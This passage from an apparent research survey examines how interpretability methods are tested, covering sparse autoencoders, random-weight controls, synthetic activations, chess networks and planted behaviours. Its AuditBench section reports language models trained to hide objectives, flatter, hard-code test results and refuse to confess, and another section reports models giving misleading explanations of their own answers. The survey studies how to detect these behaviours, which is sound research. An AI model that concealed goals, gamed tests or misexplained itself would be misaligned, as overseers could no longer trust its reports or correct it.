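Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30% of the explanations in the full set contain the phrase "related to". One neuron supposedly fires on sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate it. Another supposedly fires on pizza and related food, which might mean Italian dishes, pizza toppings or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, since its meaning is fixed. A label like "dog-related shapes" for a vision unit would be vague too, though a mask drawn on a photograph at least marks definite pixels.

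### Do the described neurons do anything?

The same team also tested causal claims. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should change how the model handles a year. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had when the prompt said 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should become 2001.

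They ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way. They therefore changed groups of neurons, chosen by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen for numbers had more effect than random neurons, but much less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations most closely tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. The model therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, and measured activations were a much better guide to them than the written explanations.

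These results cover one 2023 method and one older model, and later explanation methods score better. A failed intervention is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since the neuron might matter in a task nobody tried. But the explanations would have been little help to a researcher who wanted to edit the model.

### Explanations of untrained networks

An explanation can also correctly describe what a unit responds to without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with randomized weights.

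For each autoencoder, they explained 100 random features and scored the explanations with fuzzing. In this method, a language model reads an explanation and excerpts with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

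A randomized network can score well because it still receives real text. Even if the list of numbers for "Tuesday" is random, it is the same every time the word occurs. A feature can therefore fire only on "Tuesday", and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will be correct. Heap and colleagues tested this with a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers. Scores fell almost to chance, so the method doesn't score everything highly.

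Later layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. Suppose an activation *x* is a sum of a few directions,

*x* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

where most of the *z*s are zero. Multiplying by any matrix *W*, including a random one, gives

*Wx* = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few *z*s are active on the same words. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In small experiments, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

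They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of *p* log *p*)

Here *p* is a token's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features there depend less on single words. In randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since a feature that fires on many unrelated tokens would also have high entropy.

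*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this type of error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. The fuzzing score can accurately measure how well an explanation predicts where a feature fires without providing any evidence about whether training produced the feature.

### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomize the dictionary. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with one of these parts fixed at random values, or with the decoder's directions constrained to stay close to their random starting points.

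For the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features from each version. For each feature, it then used the description to sort 50 excerpts that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. It sorted 90% of excerpts correctly for the fully trained autoencoder and 87% for the version whose decoder had to stay near its random start (the paper gives 88% in one place). Guessing would give 50%. The comparison comes from a single training run.

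The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because the encoder could still learn. The test measures only when a feature fires, which the encoder controls, so restricting the decoder needn't lower the score much. When the team fixed the encoder at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%, so the test does detect firing patterns that are mostly random.

The decoder also had more freedom than "near random" suggests. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction of length 1 can meet this limit by combining 0.8 times its start with 0.6 times a learned direction perpendicular to that start. Its similarity to the learned direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304,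 or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these dictionaries have essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature of the model, but training can still bring their directions much closer to a feature than random directions would be.

The other tests show how much this freedom matters. These results are for one type of autoencoder in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

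| Version | Variation reproduced | Concept predicted from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best restricted version on each test. This is a fair way to show that each score can be high without full training, but no single restricted version matched the trained one on every test.

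The third column measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, which helps explain why random directions do so well. The trained autoencoder's lead over the best restricted version grew when five features were used per concept, with scores of 0.849 and 0.797 respectively.

In the causal-editing test, the model processes a statement about Paris, and researchers replace some feature values with those from a statement about Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5. A fully random decoder improved very little on that baseline, while the trained dictionary scored much higher.

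The same test was uninformative at the two other sites the team tried, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B. All versions, including the trained ones, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 there. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat layer 12 as the informative comparison. They also point out that these controls leave much of the autoencoder trained, so the results limit what the scores show about the directions but don't show that dictionary learning doesn't work. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

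### A causal test that separates them

The clearest evidence for trained dictionaries comes from a test that requires no descriptions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John".

They start with two prompts that differ only in something known, such as the name that should come next. Replacing the whole activation from the first prompt with the one from the second shows the full effect that an edit should reproduce. They then try to reproduce this effect by removing a few dictionary features from the first activation and adding a few from the second. As in activation patching, the edit can be scored by the share of the full effect it achieves.

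The test needs to limit how many features researchers can change. Without a limit, even a random dictionary could match the full replacement, because changing enough of its features amounts to swapping the whole activation. With the limit, a dictionary passes only if it keeps the information about the name in a few features.

Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with a random, fixed decoder did much worse on this test than trained dictionaries. The trained dictionaries still did worse than those Makelov and colleagues had built from the known names and positions. The trained dictionaries also sometimes missed a relevant property when a slightly stronger one was present, or split a binary property into many hard-to-interpret features.

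This supports language as a source of ground truth because researchers can swap a name in a sentence, not because the explanations are readable. They could have run the test without knowing what any feature meant. Passing the test also doesn't confirm a feature's written description, since the search can pick different features for each prompt.

Scores for descriptions are an even weaker guide when methods differ only slightly. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark in which sparse-autoencoder features were easier to explain than single neurons. By contrast, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares dictionaries with units that the language model already contains. If a dictionary with a restricted decoder can score within three points of a trained one, a lead of a few points can't settle which kind of unit the model uses.

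Training a model to write descriptions doesn't remove the problem. Heap and colleagues note that Transluce fine-tuned a small language model on the highest-scoring neuron descriptions. This makes good descriptions easier to produce, but if the score doesn't account for rare exceptions, the training won't teach the model to find them.

### The same controls on image models

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders more severely on language than on vision, so it would be unfair to count these failures against language. Korznikov and colleagues include a comparison on the image side of CLIP, between trained dictionaries from four layers and matching dictionaries with random weights. They looked at photographs that activated rarely firing features at four levels of strength. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many trained features in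 the other two were ambiguous.

Unlike the language experiments, this was an informal comparison by eye, with no scores. The random CLIP dictionaries also had no training at all, whereas the language dictionaries could learn in every part that the researchers hadn't restricted. That should have made the trained CLIP features easier to tell apart from the random ones, but the difference wasn't always clear.

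*Dead Salmons* cites a better-known example from vision, a 2018 study in which heat maps of the important pixels could still look plausible after the researchers had randomized the network's weights. A heat map that outlines a bird can seem to explain why a network answered "bird" even if it mostly reflects the edges in the photograph.

In the vision study *Network Dissection*, random mixtures of a layer's units matched labeled concepts far less often than the units themselves did, unlike the random directions in BERT. This difference doesn't establish that vision units are more meaningful, because *Network Dissection* scored each unit over a whole collection of photographs, while the BERT raters looked for any pattern in ten sentences. Ten photographs chosen by a random direction might look just as coherent, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for the same illusion in images.

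A fair comparison would apply the same test to images and text. Researchers could run the forced-choice task for photographs, or the program that predicts people's scores, on a randomized image network, and run the intruder task on a randomized language model. Without such a comparison, the random controls give reason to distrust scores for language explanations, but they don't show that image explanations are any more reliable.

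### When a model explains its own answer

Language models can also explain their own answers. These explanations cover a whole answer rather than a single unit, and they are about as readable as an explanation can be. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help predict what the model will do next.

Suppose a model reads a patient's profile, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer and predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the first model's decision depended on age and its explanation gives age as a reason, the explanation should help the predictor when the second patient is younger.

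The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. The gain would be 100% if the explanations made every prediction correct, and negative if they lowered accuracy.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. Except for the moral dilemmas, the pairs came from real records that differed in at most two respects. This avoids the implausible patients that editing one detail at a time can create. Five predictors guessed each answer. Explanations improved the guesses for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%.

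Any sensible discussion of the case might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The team takes this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

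The explanation is clear, states a general principle and would convince many readers. Only the second question showed that the principle didn't determine the answer. Hidden social bias wasn't the usual cause, though. In the income task, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. The team thinks the models mostly struggled to describe how they had used the most relevant facts.

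Even an explanation that predicts well may not describe the process inside the model. The experiment only compares answers with other answers, and doesn't involve examining units or changing activations. If a model's explanation cites a patient's age, and its answers change with age as expected, the explanation predicts its behavior well. Researchers would still have to intervene inside the network to find out which units carry the age, or whether the model used the reasoning in its explanation.

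## Networks with known answers in each modality

Researchers can test interpretations of a neural network by building a known answer into it. What the test shows depends on whether they specified which inputs activate a unit, the steps of a computation, or only the network's behavior. For example, someone can correctly report that a model flatters its users without knowing which units produce the flattery.

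### Artificial neurons

To test MAIA, the system that investigates vision units by generating and editing pictures, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built 85 artificial neurons whose behavior was known in advance, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Each is a program that takes a picture and returns a number, as a real neuron does. The number is a detector's confidence that the picture contains whatever a short text names, such as "stripes". Some neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash.

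The researchers know what these neurons respond to. There is no causal claim to check, because the neurons aren't part of a larger network.

The neuron for dogs with leashes shows why editing pictures is useful. Its top-activating photographs all contain a dog and a leash, so "dog", "leash" and "dog with a leash" fit them equally well. MAIA can remove the leash from a photograph and test whether the activation falls.

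Human judges saw each neuron's true label with two descriptions and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over that of MILAN, an older system that uses only the pictures that most activate a neuron. They preferred MAIA's 53% of the time over those of human experts, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. MAIA's lead over MILAN may come partly from a stronger underlying model, but its accuracy also dropped when the team removed its ability to generate pictures. These percentages don't show how often MAIA found the right answer, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

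The true labels also depend on the detector. If it mistakes wolves for dogs, "dogs and wolves" describes the neuron better than its official label does. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked that the detector could find every concept they used, which limited them to simple concepts.

MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes FIND, a similar test set that includes arithmetic, operations on strings of characters, and artificial neurons built from word-level tasks. Text has a small advantage here because a function that reverses a string can be labeled exactly without a detector. A neuron meant to fire on words about transport still needs something to decide whether "escalator" counts.

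### Shortcuts in image models

An image classifier may learn to recognize an object partly by something that tends to appear with it, such as a beach behind a bird. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models with shortcuts like this, covering 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the shortcut. If the object is present without the shortcut, the model lowers its score:

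score = (object detector's score) × (1 − discount)

For example, suppose the object detector scores a photographed gull at 0.9 and the discount is 60%. The model returns 0.9 if the gull is on a beach and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it is in a parking lot.

Li and colleagues then had an agent called SAIA, modeled on MAIA, look for the shortcuts. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates pictures of the object with and without the suspected shortcut. If the model's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and experiments again. In one case, it first concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognize teddy bears, then found that pictures of children interacting with the bears scored highest. Its conclusions generally predicted the models' scores better after each round.

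Some of the planted shortcuts are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman is wearing the suit. These are useful because an agent that just guessed common biases would get them wrong. SAIA also reported shortcuts in ordinary models, including an object detector that relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians, but those findings can't be checked against a known answer.

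Li and colleagues know how each of their models computes its score, but SAIA sees only the scores, so the test covers only the models' behavior. No network learned these shortcuts, but researchers can get a network to learn one by controlling its training data. Rott Shaham and colleagues used artificial pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appears against its own type of background. The pairings change in the test pictures, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds does badly.

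They trained a network on these pictures and asked MAIA which of 50 informative neurons in its final layer responded to a breed whatever the background. MAIA picked 22. The team then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, using the original, unbalanced pictures:

| Neurons used | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512, original network | 0.731 |
| 22 picked at random from the 50 | 0.705 |
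| 22 picked statistically, unbalanced pictures | 0.757 |
| 22 picked by MAIA | 0.837 |
| 22 picked statistically, balanced pictures | 0.865 |

Nobody knew beforehand which neurons responded to backgrounds, so the team couldn't check MAIA's choices individually. But the choices scored much better than chance on a task where mistaking a background neuron for a breed neuron lowers the score. MAIA also scored close to the last method in the table without seeing any balanced pictures.

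### Programs written into weights

Researchers can know every step of a network's computation if they write it directly into the weights. The handmade curve neurons are an example from vision. A compiler called Tracr turns short programs into weights for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

A hypothetical program reads a list of names and reports whether the last one appeared earlier. One attention head could look for earlier copies of the name, and one neuron could turn the result into a yes or no. An interpretation is wrong if it attributes the search to a different head, or if it describes the right head as counting names. Researchers can therefore use the same program to check claims about what a component responds to and claims about its causal role.

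The program would work just as well if the names were colored squares instead of words. However, a compiled network can be much tidier than a trained one, where the same units may take part in many computations. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, reduces this difference by training networks so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps.

### Hidden behaviors in language models

Work on planting behaviors has gone furthest in language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective. A team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as investigators.

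Researchers planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it and by training on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

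The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It removes the usual chat format and has the model continue many different passages written by a helper model. The next two tools also worked from outside the model, and the agent succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs with them.

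Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Sparse autoencoders and vocabulary projection made little difference overall. Another tool, which added a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

In some cases, though, internal tools clearly helped. For one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those subjects. But the agent found the same behavior in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that work from outside the model.

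These success rates don't show how accurate the feature descriptions were. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced relevant features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. So an agent can miss the right answer even when a description is accurate. Sheshadri and colleagues know only the behavior they planted, so an agent can also get the answer right without understanding any unit. Allowing ten guesses makes this easier, because a list of common faults such as flattery will sometimes include the right one.

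### Agents that may already know the answer

Another way to test an agent is to see whether it can reproduce published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to six analyses of language-model circuits. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of each circuit and ran experiments to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a system that read a fixed set of experimental results once and answered.

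A published finding is less reliable than a planted answer because it is itself an interpretation. Earlier work had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the agent had described the head differently, its answer would have counted as an error in the comparison, even though the published description may be wrong.

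The agent might also have seen the answer in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without running any experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. For another task, it hadn't memorized the circuit but could guess a similar algorithm.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions. If the agent had been reciting the published paper, scrambling should have made little difference. Its accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it must have been using the results. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern or because it filled in the missing information from memory.

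Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the two heads, and a good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, the score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

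where *a* is the average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. For the indirect-object circuit, the published groups averaged 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03. This supports the published grouping with evidence from the model itself. It doesn't test the descriptions, since heads that belong together can still have the wrong label.

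An agent interpreting an image model could just as easily have read about InceptionV1's curve detectors. Planting a new answer in a network avoids this problem in either modality, at least until someone publishes the answer and later models train on it.

### A network that keeps track of a chessboard

Networks trained on games are a compromise between networks with planted answers and ordinary networks. They learn in the usual way, but the rules of the game determine many facts about each input exactly. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such facts to test sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*.

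One study used a transformer trained to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games. A record lists the moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but does not show the board. The network still makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had found the positions of the pieces in its activations. A chess program can replay the moves to determine where every piece is. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, this gives 768 true-or-false properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

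Coverage measures how well single features match these properties. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues found the feature that predicted it best and took its F1 score, then averaged the scores over all the properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the features together reveal the position. For each property, the team found the features that correctly indicated it at least 95% of the times they fired, then predicted the property in new games whenever any of those features fired.

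Coverage and reconstruction can differ a great deal. Suppose 100 boards have a knight on f3, and one feature fires on 50 of them and another on the remaining 50. If neither fires anywhere else, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Coverage for this property is therefore 0.67, but reconstruction is perfect because the two features together identify every board with the knight.

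The team trained over 500 dictionaries for chess and as many for Othello, a simpler board game. These are the best scores:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

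A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the correct answers to read one property from the activations. The probes' high scores show that the activations contain almost all the information about the board. The dictionaries, which are trained without those answers, recover much of the position but usually don't have a separate feature for each piece on each square, so a feature that a researcher labeled "knight on f3" would often represent something narrower.

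The untrained networks did far worse than the trained ones, whereas in Heap and colleagues' experiments on a large language model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped. The results probably differ because a feature can fire on "Tuesday" even if the network has learned nothing, while a knight's position depends on the whole sequence of moves. Properties that no single token reveals are therefore better for testing what a network learned in training.

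Even so, some properties can be guessed from surface clues. Shi and colleagues point out that dictionaries from the chess network's first layer scored 0.52 on reconstruction, although probes found little information about the board there. The score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, because the dictionaries had been credited for pieces that hadn't moved. Probes on an untrained network also scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, which tends to depend on how long the game has lasted. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

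A low score can also mean that the network doesn't represent the property well. For 6 of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins, even the probes scored below 0.95, and the dictionaries did worst on those concepts too. Since the researchers chose the list of properties, a feature for something they hadn't thought of would not count toward the score.

### Do game transcripts count as language?

The chess network has the same architecture as a language model and the same task of predicting what comes next, so the results are relevant to methods for interpreting language models. They are weaker evidence that language offers better ground truth, because the answers come from the rules of chess, which would label a photograph of a chessboard just as exactly. Ordinary text has no such rules to determine what a reader should believe about the situation after each word. Karvonen and colleagues say that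 developing comparable measures for natural language remains a significant challenge.

A network given the transcript has to work out from the moves where the knight is. A photograph shows the knight on f3, so a unit that responds to it may only be matching a shape. The transcript has this advantage because it hides the board, though, and researchers could do the same with images by showing a network a series of pictures that each contain a single move.

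In either form, the rules establish only what is true of the input. Finding out whether the network uses a particular feature to choose its moves would take an intervention.

### Activations with known directions

Researchers can also generate activations themselves, without a network. They choose a set of directions, then make each activation by adding up a few of them, picked at random and scaled by random amounts. They then train a sparse autoencoder on only these sums and check whether it recovers the directions. The activations come from neither images nor text.

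Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained dictionaries with 3,200 features. Two kinds of dictionary reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the directions. A direction counted as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. A dictionary can therefore reproduce much of the variation while missing nearly all the directions. The directions were independent, which makes these activations simpler than those of a real network.

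In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the data more realistic. Some of their 16,384 directions are active more often than others, some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a "parent" direction is active, as a feature for poodles might require one for dogs. They call this a lower-bound test. The data are sums of directions, exactly as sparse autoencoders assume, so a method that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model.

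In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) then used these activations to check the scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing language-model dictionaries. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of different kinds on the artificial activations and added a perfect one, which contained 4,096 of the true directions and gave their exact values. A good score should rank the perfect dictionary first.

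One score, spurious correlation removal, failed badly. At its usual setting, which removes ten features, it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male. It removes the features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears. The perfect dictionary was incomplete, but it contained both of the directions that each classifier had confused. One possible explanation for the low ranking is that the perfect dictionary stores the unwanted concept in a single feature, so the test also removes nine unrelated features.

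Chanin also measured whether dictionaries with more accurate directions got higher scores. These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that a score puts the dictionaries in exactly the right order:

| Score | Few features used or removed | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a known feature (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
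| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important for recognizing one category, such as a profession, and checks whether other categories can still be recognized. At its usual setting of ten features, its score was almost unrelated to accuracy. Spurious correlation removal tracked accuracy better at that setting but gave worse dictionaries higher scores when it removed 500 features. Predicting a known feature was the most consistent of the three tests, but nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99 when the prediction could use 16 features, so this score can't distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones.

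The failures might be due to the artificial data, especially since Chanin also helped create it. But Chanin found supporting evidence in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features removed, both removal scores fell as the model's dictionaries were trained, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

Some of the scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary. With 50 features removed, the targeted probe perturbation score averaged 0.094, but two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. The automated explanation score was much steadier, with an average of 0.839 and a required difference of 0.016.

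A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, and artificial activations can't show whether this one does. Their directions are known but aren't tied to any words, so a written explanation of them can't be right or wrong. Artificial activations therefore provide the most exact answers but can't test the written descriptions that make language attractive.

### Are planted answers easier to find than learned ones?

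The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. It might stand out because researchers added it in one short burst of training, or it might have a form that no ordinary network would learn.

*AuditBench* provides the most direct measurement, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviors in different ways. The behaviors were easiest to find in models that had learned them from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on these models. The behaviors were hardest to find in models that had learned them from conversations and received the stronger training, where the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs.

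Whether internal tools helped the agent also depended on how the models were trained, so results from the easiest models alone would have been misleading. On those models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 points after training on conversations.

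Researchers gave each of the 56 models its behavior deliberately, so these results don't show how hard it would be to find a behavior that a model acquired by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect it would be harder, citing work by Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. Behaviors that emerge from broad training may be more spread out.

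If planted answers are easier to recover than those in ordinary networks, a method's failure is more informative than its success. A dictionary that can't recover directions from artificial sums probably won't recover them from a language model, but one that can may still fail on the language model. This reasoning is weaker if the planted mechanism is unusual as well as easy to recover. A method might fail on a compiled program because it relies on the untidy weights of a trained network, yet work well on an ordinary model.

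The objection largely doesn't apply to the chess network, since nobody built in its knowledge of the board. It partly applies to the dog classifier, because researchers arranged the backgrounds, though the network learned to use them. However, researchers know less about what is inside either network than about what is inside a compiled program.

In vision, Li and colleagues can change the strength of a shortcut by adjusting the discount, which helps show how weak a shortcut an agent can detect. But all 130 of their models have the same two-part design, so they can't show whether the method of planting a shortcut matters as much for images as it did for language models. Researchers could test this by planting the same shortcut in image classifiers in several ways, such as using biased photographs from the start of training or adding a little extra training at the end, and comparing how often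 an agent finds it.
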